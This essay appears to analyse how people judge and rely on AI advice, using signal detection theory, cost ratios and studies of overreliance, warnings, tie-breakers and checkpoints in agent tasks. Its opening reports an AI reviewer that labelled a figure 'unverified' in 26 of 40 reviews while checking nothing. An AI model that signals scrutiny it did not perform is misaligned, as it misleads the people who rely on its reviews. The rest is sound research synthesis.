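When Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% but it was actually 30%, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the errors it missed wasted 135 minutes. Lijo also tried telling the reviewer to treat the 3% figure as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified but checked nothing.

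The experiment used one AI model, with planted errors and with costs written into the instructions, so it does not show how people behave. People have to work out the costs themselves, and they can get tired or bored.

### When the person who checks doesn't bear the loss

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker weighs their effort against their own reward for success, which is usually smaller than the employer's.

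In the paper's main example, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. A success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 more to the employer, who also bears 30% of the worker's cost of effort. Doing the task by hand raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points, which is worth 1.4 units to the worker. A worker who is poor at spotting AI errors will therefore give the task to the AI and leave its answer unchecked if doing it by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. If it takes 2, the worker gains 0.6 by using the AI. The employer loses 2.6 from the lower success rate and saves 0.6 in effort, for a net loss of 2.

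A better AI can make this worse. If the AI becomes 70% accurate, the worker hands over any task that costs more than 0.7 to do by hand. A worker whose cost is 1 therefore stops doing the task, which leaves the employer 1 unit worse off.

In this model, a worker does best by handing over either all tasks or none, because the gain or loss is proportional to the share handed over. A slight improvement in the AI or in the worker's ability to check it can therefore change how the worker handles every task. Workers who overrate the AI hand over more tasks, and the quality of work falls in more cases. Those who underrate it do more by hand and miss some of its benefits. If the employer can observe checking, rewarding it makes checked delegation more common.

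Huang and colleagues show how to fit their model to data, using 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% when using the AI. The AI alone matched them in 36.8%. Using the AI cut the clinician's average time per case from 173 seconds to 117. If their model is right, the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician's results can't test the model, though, and chance could easily explain the two-case difference between working alone and using the AI.

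### Advice that stops people from looking further

Good advice can also lead people to investigate less. In Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, a doctor decides whether to treat patients of three kinds:

| Patients | Share | Value of treating |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 10% | 3 |
| Low risk | 30% | 1 |
| Treatment is harmful | 60% | −3 |

Without AI, the doctor does some diagnostic work and makes decisions worth 0.364 per patient on average. When an AI identifies every severe patient without error, the doctor treats those patients and no longer finds it worthwhile to investigate the rest, so the low-risk patients go untreated. The value of the decisions falls by 17.6%, to 0.300 per patient. Patients bear that loss, but the doctor is still better off because she saves diagnostic effort equivalent to 0.244 per patient.

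Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen when there are only two possibilities, such as an answer being right or wrong. But they assume that getting information takes more effort the more uncertainty it removes, so confirming something nearly certain takes little effort. A test that always takes 18 minutes does not fit this assumption.

For example, the weak check that scored half of the patches at 99% and half at 81% cut the average cost per patch from 0.3 hours to 0.195. But the programmer also stopped testing the patches scored at 99%, so one in 200 of all patches was wrongly accepted, compared with none when every patch was tested. The change benefits someone who bears all the costs, but not a customer who only sees the bugs. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend recording what people look up after they receive AI advice, as well as what they decide.

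### Checking a long task in stages

An AI agent that fills a shopping cart or edits an image takes many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the ones after it. If each of ten steps is 90% likely to be right, the whole task has a 35% chance of being right. The user can check only the final result, check every step, or do something in between.

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise AI agents. When the final result was wrong, participants usually looked through the steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end.

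A simplified version of their model shows how much an earlier check can save. Suppose each step is right with probability *p* and the user checks only after *n* steps. An error at step *m* means redoing *n* − *m* + 1 steps, and each step fails (1 − *p*)/*p* times on average before it succeeds. The expected number of redone steps is

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

With ten steps and *p* = 0.9, the agent redoes 6.1 steps on average. If the user also checks after step five, the agent redoes 3.3. At ten seconds a step, the extra check saves about 28 seconds of waiting and some of the time spent looking for the error. The check is worthwhile if it takes less time than it saves.

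Zhou and colleagues' full model also allows reliability and timing to vary from step to step. It works backward from the last step to find the checkpoints that minimize the user's total time. In a simulated 16-step task, the best schedule had a check after almost every step when each step was at most 70% reliable, and only one check, at the end, when each was 99% reliable. Random checkpoints at the best frequency were only slightly slower, so the number of checks seems to matter more than their exact placement.

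They then tested the schedule on 48 people recruited from a university community. Each person supervised a simulated agent in three tasks: shopping, image editing and a cooking game. They did each task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The two versions of a task had different content but an error in the same place. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and of the two methods.

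Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Most of the benefit came when the error was early, where checkpoints saved about 29% of the time. They saved 2% when the error came in the middle and added 4.5% when it came late. Participants made more checks, but each took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to review.

The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because every task in the comparison contained an error. At the reliability the researchers assumed, about a third of tasks would contain no errors, and checkpoints would only slow those down.

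The model also includes only the user's time, but some actions can cause irreversible harm. Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring a check before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. The two-threshold rule has nearly the same result when the possible loss is large. If the user would lose 100 hours by deleting the wrong file, and looking at it first takes a minute, they should look unless they are more than 99.98% sure it is the right file.

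## Where do people set the threshold in practice?

The best threshold depends on costs, error rates and sensitivity, and few people work it out. In some experiments people reject AI answers they should accept, and in others they accept nearly everything.

### People who already have an answer

The ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled cover 1,229 people and 3,220 cases. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, endoscopists judged growths filmed during colonoscopies, and laypeople judged headlines, videos, online reviews and whether offenders would be rearrested. When the AI disagreed with a person and was right, the person adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, the person still adopted its answer 20% of the time. From these two shares we can calculate sensitivity and criterion:

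$$d' = z(0.34) - z(0.20) = -0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43$$

$$c = -\frac{-0.41 - 0.84}{2} = 0.63$$

People could barely tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and they were reluctant to accept either.

That reluctance is hard to justify, because the AI was right in about 62% of disagreements. If both mistakes are equally bad, the formula for *c\** gives a best criterion of −1.1. The table shows what this means for 1,000 cases, including 340 disagreements.

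| Policy | False rejections | False acceptances | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people did (*c* = 0.63) | 139 | 26 | 165 |
| Best criterion (*c* = −1.1) | 19 | 106 | 125 |
| Always accept the AI's answer | 0 | 130 | 130 |
| Always keep one's own answer | 210 | 0 | 210 |

Even the best criterion prevents only five more mistakes than always accepting, because people's sensitivity was so low.

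The observed criterion would be the best one if a false acceptance were about 2.1 times as bad as a false rejection. The harm from wrong answers can't easily explain such a ratio. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a lesion is harmless and the AI classifies it as cancer. A false acceptance leads to a needless biopsy, and a false rejection leaves a cancer untreated. If the dermatologist suspects cancer and the AI classifies the lesion as harmless, a false acceptance leaves a cancer untreated and a false rejection leads to a needless biopsy. A dermatologist who cared only about patients would therefore be readier to accept the AI's answer in the first case and more reluctant in the second. Reluctance in both cases suggests that people underestimate the AI, or that following it has some personal disadvantage, such as looking dependent on it.

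These calculations use pooled averages, so they don't describe any one person or task. In four datasets, nobody judged the same case both with and without advice, so Berger and colleagues inferred acceptance by comparing groups. If nobody in the unaided group disagreed with the AI on a case, the researchers recorded an acceptance rate of zero, which can make people look more reluctant to accept advice than they were. Averaging over people with different criteria also tends to make sensitivity look too low. Higher sensitivity would move the best criterion closer to zero, but it would still be negative because the AI was right in most disagreements.

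Reluctance to accept the AI's answers did more harm in some tasks than in others. For fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. If their errors were unrelated, the AI was right in about 87% of disagreements, and people would have gained a lot by accepting its answers more often. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, so under the same assumption the AI was right in only about 42% of disagreements. People's criterion for that task was already close to neutral, and only better sensitivity would have helped much. People who did badly without help were no more willing to accept advice than people who did well, although they had more to gain from it.

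### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger and colleagues tested a procedure that doesn't ask anyone to judge advice. A person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer decides the case. With *p*A for the AI's accuracy, *p*H for each person's and unrelated errors, the share of right decisions is

$$p_H p_A + p_H^2(1 - p_A) + (1 - p_H)\,p_A\,p_H$$

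The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right and the second agrees, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. If the AI is right 90% of the time and each person 80%, the procedure is right 92.8% of the time and needs a second person in 26% of cases.

Berger and colleagues tested this on the ten datasets by using judgments that people had made without AI to simulate every possible pair. The procedure was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second opinion in 20% of cases for expert endoscopists and 49% for fake hotel reviews. On average, it took about eight second opinions to get one more decision right.

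When the AI and the first person disagreed, the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and 53% of the cases where it was wrong. The second person's sensitivity was therefore 0.48, barely above the 0.43 of people with advice, but their criterion was −0.31 instead of 0.63. Judging by these averages, the procedure works mainly because it removes the first person's reluctance to change their mind.

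In the pooled figures, tie-breakers made about 130 mistakes per 1,000 cases, the same number as someone who always sided with the AI. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the AI alone would have done as well, without taking the second person's time. But the tie-breakers made fewer false acceptances, so using them is better than always siding with the AI if a false acceptance is the worse mistake.

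If a false acceptance costs much more than a false rejection, people with advice do better than the procedure because they reject more wrong answers. The procedure was right 10.4 percentage points more often than they were when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. With an AI that is right 77% of the time, the procedure makes 80 fewer false rejections and 27 more false acceptances per 1,000 cases. Its advantage disappears when a false acceptance costs about 2.9 times as much as a false rejection. The acceptance rates in disagreements give a lower limit, about 1.8.

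The tie-breaker's skill matters a lot. In the five datasets that allowed the comparison, people in the weakest third gained 17 points over using AI advice when the tie-breaker came from the strongest third, but lost one point when the tie-breaker was also weak. A hospital could, for example, have a junior doctor and an AI read every scan, and call in a senior doctor only when they disagree.

Four of the datasets also include AI advice with explanations, in 16 versions. The tie-breaking procedure was more accurate than advice with explanations in 11 of them, about as accurate in two and less accurate in three. All three were versions of the hotel-review task, where a tie-breaker is little better than chance.

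### People who ask a chatbot

In other experiments, people accept AI answers far too often. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. They gave 359 people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the test's best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs 5.

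About two-thirds of the participants could open a chatbot next to each puzzle. Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. These participants opened it for just over half of the puzzles, and followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Whether or not they opened it, they solved 71% of the puzzles for which it was set to be right and 31.5% of those for which it was set to be wrong. People without a chatbot solved 46%.

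These rates aren't directly comparable with those of Berger and colleagues, which cover only disagreements. Many people who followed the chatbot would have given the same answer anyway, especially as its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of themselves. To correct for this roughly, suppose the people who opened the chatbot would also have solved 46% of the puzzles alone. The whole group should then solve 71% when the chatbot was right and 32% when it was wrong, almost exactly what Shaw and Nave recorded. When the chatbot was wrong, at most 20% of those who opened it reached the right answer, so at least 56% of the people who would have been right gave up their answer. When it was right, about 87% of the people who would have been wrong adopted its answer.

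| In disagreements | Berger and colleagues | Shaw and Nave (rough estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers adopted | 34% | 87% |
| Wrong AI answers adopted | 20% | 56% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Criterion (*c*) | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Best criterion at equal costs | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| How often the AI was right | 62% | 54% |
| How often it would have to be right to justify the criterion | 43% | 65% |

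The behavior looks less extreme in the last two rows. At equal costs, Shaw and Nave's participants would have been justified in accepting as readily as they did if the chatbot had been correct in 65% of disagreements instead of 54%. They didn't know that it was wrong half the time, and it wasn't foolish to expect better. Shaw and Nave agree that surrender can be rational when the AI is better than the person.

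More worryingly, participants with the chatbot were 77% confident in their answers on average, compared with 65% for those without it, even though half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers. Someone who feels this sure will accept answers whose actual chance of being correct is below their own threshold.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some of their 450 participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and followed 92% of its right answers, compared with 88%. Without correcting for answers that people would have given anyway, these rates imply that they were much better than the control group at telling right answers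 from wrong ones (a sensitivity of about 1.2, compared with 0.3), but only a little more skeptical (a criterion of −0.8, compared with −1.0). They probably did more of the thinking themselves, since they solved 64% of the puzzles they did without the chatbot, compared with 42% for the control group. Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so it's unclear which of them helped.

### Does it matter who answers first?

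One difference between the two sets of results is when people saw the AI's answer. In six of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people recorded their own judgment before seeing the advice, and they tended to stick to it. Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chatbot before forming their own answer. It is easier to adopt the AI's answer at that point, because people have no reasons of their own to set aside and no mistake to admit.

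*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports Shaw's recommendation that people who want to protect their skills or critical thinking answer first, before seeing the AI's answer. This may well prevent false acceptances. But if people then behave like those in Berger and colleagues' datasets, they will reject about two-thirds of the correct AI answers they disagree with.

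Answering before seeing the advice can't be the whole explanation, though. In Berger and colleagues' other four datasets, people saw the advice along with the case, and they were still less likely than an independent tie-breaker to side with a correct AI. The freelancers in Almog's experiment did answer first, yet those with privacy switched to the AI's answer in most disagreements, perhaps because they knew how accurate the AI was.

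Shaw and Nave's participants also chose when to open the chatbot, so they already wanted its answer, while Berger and colleagues' participants got advice whether they wanted it or not. The chatbot gave a short explanation too, which could make even a wrong answer persuasive. A reliance rate measured in one workflow is therefore a poor guide to another. If a company replaces automatic suggestions with a chat window, its employees may go from rejecting too many answers to accepting too many.

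### Moving the line, but not far enough

Experiments on perception and memory show how people respond when researchers change the consequences of mistakes or the base rate. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2026), 319 people looked briefly at two squares and said which contained more dots. On some trials, correctly choosing one side earned three points instead of one. On others, the researchers told participants that one side was three times as likely to be correct.

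The points and the odds call for the same change: a person should choose the less favored side only when the likelihood ratio for it is above 3. The criterion should therefore move by ln 3/*d′*, or 1.1 for someone with a sensitivity of 1. In every condition, people moved their criterion in the right direction but not far enough, and they moved it less for points than for odds. If people judge AI answers the same way, telling reviewers that false acceptances are three times as costly will change their behavior less than an equivalent change in the AI's error rate.

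The shortfall is largest when the evidence is weak. Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015), in *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, showed 112 students a series of computer-generated people and later asked which ones they had seen. The figures were so similar that the students said they had seen 51% of the old ones and 46% of the new ones. In some blocks, the researchers told them that 70% of the figures were old. The students should then have answered "old" nearly every time, which would have made them right in 70% of cases, but they kept judging each figure individually.

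High stakes didn't solve the problem. In another version of the task, the students played a security patrol looking for suspicious people. In some blocks, anyone they picked out would only be questioned, and the instructions stressed that they must not miss anyone suspicious. In others, anyone they picked out would be hunted down and probably injured, so the instructions stressed that they must not pick out anyone innocent. The students still often made the mistake they were supposed to avoid, and feedback after each decision reduced it only moderately. A later experiment offered money, with similar results. In the last experiment, Kantner and colleagues removed the study phase, so the students had no memories to use, but they made the mistake they were supposed to avoid only modestly less often.

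Kantner and colleagues think people rely too much on the evidence in front of them, however poor it is. They quote David Green and John Swets, two founders of signal detection theory, whose older explanation is that an observer who follows an extreme criterion makes the same decisions as someone who isn't looking, and finds it hard to believe that this is "performing responsibly." People who review AI answers may feel the same way. If they can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, the best policy may be to accept or reject everything, which would look like doing no work.

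*Suboptimal but intact integration of Bayesian components during perceptual decision-making in autism* describes a base-rate experiment whose results fit this explanation. For both autistic and non-autistic participants, the criterion was further from the best one when the images were fainter.

Other explanations are that people misjudge the base rate, or that they use probability matching, which means choosing each answer about as often as it is right instead of always choosing the likelier one. *Human online adaptation to changes in prior probability* compares people who chose between two answers with people who set the criterion themselves. Both groups moved the criterion too little, but those who set it themselves came closer to the best position. Misjudging the base rate should have affected both groups equally, so some of the shortfall probably comes from how people turn what they know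 into a choice. This suggests letting reviewers set a threshold explicitly instead of only telling them how often the AI is right.

### How much of an aid's value people use

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how much accuracy people lose when they shift their threshold too little. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether an image of random dots was mostly orange or mostly blue. An automated aid gave its answer before the image appeared, and participants knew it was right 93% of the time. They were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, so they would have done better by copying its answer every time.

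The best possible result is higher still. If the aid reports how strong its evidence is, its errors are unrelated to the person's, and the person gives each source the right weight, their joint sensitivity is

$$\sqrt{d'^2_{\text{person}} + d'^2_{\text{aid}}}$$

The aid had a sensitivity of 3 and the participants about 2, so they could have reached about 3.6 together. They reached about 2.6. Bartlett and McCarley compared this with seven ways of combining the two judgments:

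| Method | Sensitivity compared with what people achieved |
|---|---|
| Weigh both by how sensitive they are | +1.00 |
| Weigh both equally | +0.92 |
| Shift the criterion by the best amount after each verdict | +0.69 |
| Answer "orange" unless both say blue | +0.46 |
| Always follow whichever is more sensitive | +0.29 |
| Follow the aid in 93% of disagreements, chosen at random | +0.11 |
| Flip a coin in disagreements | −0.27 |

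The participants did clearly better than a coin flip and about as well as someone who follows the aid in 93% of disagreements, chosen at random.

They probably weren't using that method, because their criterion moved much less than it would require. On average, the criterion shifted by 0.54 toward orange after the aid said "orange" and by 0.60 toward blue after it said "blue." The best shift was 1.19 in both cases, so they leaned toward the aid's answer only about half as far as they should have. With equal costs, shifts of this size would suit an aid that is right about 77% of the time, but this aid was right 93% of the time.

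Bartlett and McCarley couldn't rule out another explanation that fit their data almost as well. Each participant may have sided with the aid in disagreements at some fixed rate, with the rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% across participants. They favor the small shift in criterion because it seems unlikely that people would have no common tendency. The difference matters to a manager because people who shift their criterion overrule the aid mostly when they are confident, while people with a fixed rate overrule it regardless of what they see.

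In two of the experiments, the aid also gave a number showing how strong its evidence was. Participants could have followed the aid when the number was high and relied on their own judgment when it was low, but they did no better than those who saw only "orange" or "blue." Awarding points for right answers and taking them away for wrong ones made no clear difference either.

Moving the criterion too little hurts performance more as the aid improves. For a person with a sensitivity of 2 and equal costs, the best criterion for accepting an aid's verdict is −0.9 if the aid is right 85% of the time and −1.6 if it is right 96% of the time. Someone who always moves only halfway from 0 to the best criterion is off by 0.4 with the weaker aid and 0.8 with the better one. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, performance fell furthest below the best possible level when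 the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

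## When does more skepticism make decisions worse?

Since some people reject too many AI answers and others accept too many, making everyone more skeptical should help some and harm others.

Skepticism matters to a decision only if it changes which answers people accept. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, separate skepticism from verification and reliance, because a person can doubt an answer and use it anyway, or reject it without finding an error. To judge a warning or any other measure meant to reduce overreliance, we need to know how many answers people reject because of it, and how many of those were right.

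### The net-benefit condition

Suppose a measure lowers the share of wrong answers that people accept by Δ*F*, and the share of right answers that they accept by Δ*T*. A fraction 1 − π of all answers are wrong, so the measure prevents (1 − π)Δ*F* false acceptances per answer, and each one saves *a*. It also adds πΔ*T* false rejections per answer, at a cost of *r* each. If it takes up time worth *t* per answer as well, it helps only when

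$$(1-\pi)\,a\,\Delta F > \pi\,r\,\Delta T + t$$

When the time is negligible, dividing both sides by (1 − π)*r*Δ*F* gives

$$\frac{a}{r} > \frac{\pi\,\Delta T}{(1-\pi)\,\Delta F}$$

The right side is the break-even cost ratio, the number of right answers people newly reject for each wrong answer they newly reject. If it is 13, the measure is worthwhile only if a false acceptance is more than 13 times as bad as a false rejection.

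If accepting a wrong answer is 9 times as bad as rejecting a right one, people should reject answers that are less than 90% likely to be right. The same threshold applies to a batch of answers, so a measure that makes people more skeptical helps if less than 90% of the answers it leads them to reject are right.

### The same warning from different starting points

The reviewer from the earlier example has 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and a sensitivity of 1.5, with *a* = 9 and *r* = 1. A warning raises the reviewer's criterion by 0.5, making them more reluctant to accept answers, but doesn't improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

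| Criterion before the warning | Wrong answers newly rejected | Right answers newly rejected | Share of these rejections that were right answers | Break-even cost ratio | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 20 | 59 | 75% | 3 | 575 → 456 |
| −0.5 | 17 | 109 | 86% | 6 | 456 → 408 |
| 0 | 12 | 157 | 93% | 13 | 408 → 456 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 178 | 96% | 27 | 456 → 575 |

If the reviewer starts with a threshold of 0, the warning reduces false acceptances from 23 to 11 but makes the reviewer reject 157 more correct answers. The prevented mistakes would have cost 109 and the new ones cost 157, so the total cost rises from 408 to 456. If the reviewer starts at −1, the same warning lowers the total from 575 to 456.

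Whether the warning helps depends on the reviewer's starting criterion. With these costs, the best criterion is 0, and the warning helps anyone who starts below −0.25 and harms anyone who starts above it. A warning strong enough to move the reviewer from −1 to beyond +1 would also leave them worse off than no warning.

A useful warning can still take more time than it saves. If mistakes are measured in hours lost, as they were for the programmer, the reviewer who starts at −1 saves 119 hours per 1,000 answers, or about seven minutes per answer. If the warning also makes them spend ten more minutes on each answer, and the extra time doesn't improve their judgment further, they lose about three minutes per answer.

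The same half-step warning would break even at different cost ratios for the two groups in the previous section. In the pooled data from Berger and colleagues, people who disagreed with the AI had a criterion of about 0.6, and the warning would break even at a ratio of 2.3. Shaw and Nave's chatbot users had a criterion of about −0.6, and the warning would break even at 0.8, so it would help them even if both mistakes were equally bad.

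An organization usually sends the same warning to everyone, and a group's average criterion can hide the harm. If half of a company's reviewers are at −0.5 and half are at 0.5, their average is exactly right. But the warning would save 48 per 1,000 answers for the reviewers at −0.5 and lose 119 per 1,000 for those at 0.5.

### Why skepticism looks better in experiments

The break-even ratio is proportional to the base-rate odds that an answer is right, so it rises steeply as the AI gets more answers right. For a reviewer who starts at 0, the half-step warning breaks even at a ratio of 1.4 when 50% of answers are right, 13 when 90% are, and 143 when 99% are.

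Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, make a similar argument about news. They simulated a score that rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. Because misinformation is rare, measures against it hardly changed the score, while measures that raised trust in reliable sources could change it much more. The same holds for the reviewer, even with a cost ratio of 9. If 99% of the answers are right and the reviewer is at the midpoint, eliminating every false acceptance would save about 20 per 1,000 answers, as would accepting another 2% of the right answers.

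Experiments often include far more wrong answers than people meet in practice, because researchers need enough of them to measure anything. Shaw and Nave's chatbot, for example, was wrong half the time. Such high error rates make skepticism look more useful than it is in practice. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, and a warning moves reviewers' acceptance threshold from −1 to −0.5. In an experiment where half of the answers are wrong, their accuracy rises from 68% to 75%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the same change lowers their accuracy from 90% to 86%.

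A manager should therefore take Δ*F* and Δ*T* from such an experiment, but use their own base rate and costs in the condition. The result is still only an estimate, because the mix of answers in an experiment can change how people respond. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, warns that general skepticism after an intervention may be an artifact of studies with too many false items.

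### What a fall in overreliance can mean

A measure can change the criterion, the sensitivity or both. The four measures in the table below have the same effect on false acceptances but differ in every other way. The reviewer starts with the criterion at the midpoint and a sensitivity of 1.5.

| Effect of the measure | *d′* | *c* | False acceptances | False rejections | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
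| None (before the measure) | 1.5 | 0 | 23 | 204 | 408 |
| Higher sensitivity only | 2.5 | 0 | 11 | 95 | 190 |
| Higher sensitivity and more reluctance | 2 | 0.25 | 11 | 204 | 299 |
| More reluctance only | 1.5 | 0.5 | 11 | 361 | 456 |
| Lower sensitivity and more reluctance | 1 | 0.75 | 11 | 539 | 634 |

A study that recorded only how often people followed wrong answers would report that all four measures were equally successful, even though one cuts the total cost by more than half and another raises it by more than half. The last row could describe a measure that tires or distracts people, so that they judge each answer less well and reject more of them to be safe.

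To tell whether more skepticism made decisions worse, a researcher needs to know how often people rejected right AI answers as well as wrong ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts what people do when the AI contradicts their first answer and one of the two is right. If the person was right, they can keep their answer or wrongly switch, and these counts give the share of wrong AI answers that people accept. If the AI was right, the person can switch or wrongly keep their answer, which gives the share of right AI answers that people accept. However, according to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, studies of interventions meant to make people think harder have often used metrics that capture only over-reliance. The review also found that several interventions had a neutral or negative effect on appropriate reliance.

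Misinformation research has examples of both patterns. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found that common interventions made people doubt accurate information as well as false claims. Higher sensitivity alone would have increased their belief in accurate information, so at least part of the effect was a shift in criterion. By contrast, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that a warning helped people detect false AI-generated content without significantly reducing their belief in genuine content. This matches the row in which people become both better judges and more reluctant to accept answers, and false rejections stay at 204.

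When most AI answers are right, a finding that people accept fewer wrong answers "without significantly reducing" their acceptance of right ones needs some care. If an AI is right 99% of the time and accepting a wrong answer is 9 times as bad as rejecting a right one, a one-percentage-point drop in the share of right answers accepted cancels the benefit of an 11-point drop in the share of wrong answers accepted. A small experiment could easily miss a one-point drop.

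Researchers can measure how well people tell true from false separately from how much they lean toward doubt. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined results from more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news (a standardized difference of 1.12), but they were also slightly better at doubting false news than at believing true news (a difference of 0.32). A general reminder to be doubtful would strengthen the bias that people like these already have.

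### How much people rely on the AI, and how well

Researchers have built two frameworks to separate the amount of reliance from its quality. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, consider yes-or-no decisions, where rejecting a wrong recommendation automatically gives the right answer. The quantity of reliance is the share of recommendations that a person follows, written *S* here. If the AI is right with probability π, the person's final accuracy must lie between two limits:

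$$\text{lowest} = |\pi + S - 1| \qquad \text{highest} = 1 - |\pi - S|$$

Someone who follows 70% of the recommendations from an AI that is right 70% of the time can be anywhere from 40% to 100% accurate. The quality of reliance, *Q*, is the person's position in this range, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top.

Schoeffer and colleagues say that people over-rely when they follow a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets right, and under-rely when they follow a smaller share. The reviewer at the midpoint accepts 23 wrong answers but still under-relies by this definition, because they follow 72% of the answers and 90% are right. In a yes-or-no task, someone who follows less than 80% of the recommendations from a 90%-accurate AI can't be more accurate than the AI alone, whichever recommendations they follow. They may still be worth employing if false acceptances are much worse than false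 rejections.

Accuracy can mislead as badly as a count of false acceptances. In a hypothetical example from the paper, an AI is right 70% of the time. People follow half of its recommendations, without being able to tell which are right, and get 50% of decisions right. One type of explanation makes them follow 30% of the recommendations, all of them right. Another makes them follow 90%, including every wrong one. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases. But per 100 decisions, the first explanation leads to 40 false rejections and no false acceptances, while the second leads to 10 false rejections and 30 false acceptances. If a false rejection costs 1 and a false acceptance costs 9, the mistakes cost 40 with the first explanation and 280 with the second.

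Schoeffer and colleagues applied the framework to an earlier experiment on AI explanations and fairness, in which the AI was right 57.1% of the time. The sensitivities and criteria in this table follow from their figures.

| | No explanation | Explanation highlights gendered features | Explanation highlights task-relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | 59.6% | 56.5% | 61.0% |
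| False acceptances | 21.5% | 20.7% | 23.5% |
| False rejections | 19.0% | 21.3% | 19.6% |
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 58.0% | 56.9% |
| *d′* | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| *c* | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.26 |

When the explanations highlighted gendered features, people followed almost exactly as many recommendations as the AI got right. Their accuracy still fell, because false rejections rose by 2.3 points while false acceptances fell by 0.8 points. That trade is worthwhile only if a false acceptance costs more than about 2.9 times as much as a false rejection. Highlighting task-relevant features increased both kinds of mistake, so no cost ratio could justify it. These differences are small, and some may be due to chance.

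*Q* is not a substitute for sensitivity. If *S* is between 1 − π and π, the formula for *Q* reduces to the share of wrong answers that the person rejects. The warning that moves the reviewer from 0 to 0.5 raises *Q* from 0.77 to 0.89, although their sensitivity stays the same and the total cost goes up. For someone who decides at random, *Q* also depends on how often they follow the AI. If the AI is right 70% of the time, *Q* is 0.5 for a person who follows half of its recommendations and 0.3 for one who follows 70%.

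Luck can also look like skill in small samples. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if seven of an AI's ten recommendations are right, a person who picks seven to follow at random has an 18% chance of being right more often than the AI.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases?

The framework from Guo and colleagues measures the loss from each problem. They begin by noting that people with AI help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet in some of the same studies, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should follow it less.

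Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people's actual score with three others. The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best choice in every disagreement. The matched benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does, but picks the best cases in which to do so. The two losses are then

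$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{\text{benchmark} - \text{matched benchmark}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{baseline}}$$

$$\text{discrimination loss} = \frac{\text{matched benchmark} - \text{actual score}}{\text{benchmark} - \text{baseline}}$$

In Berger and colleagues' pooled figures, people and the AI disagreed in 340 of 1,000 cases, and the AI was right in 210 of those. People followed it in about 97 and made 165 mistakes. An ideal decision-maker who always knew who was right, but could follow the AI only 97 times, would choose 97 cases where it was right and wrongly reject its other 113 right answers. So 113 of the 165 mistakes come from following the AI too rarely, and the other 52 come from following it in the wrong cases. Always following the AI would lead to 130 mistakes, and dividing by that number gives losses of 0.87 (113/130) and 0.40 (52/130). A warning would increase the larger loss,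 which comes from following the AI too rarely.

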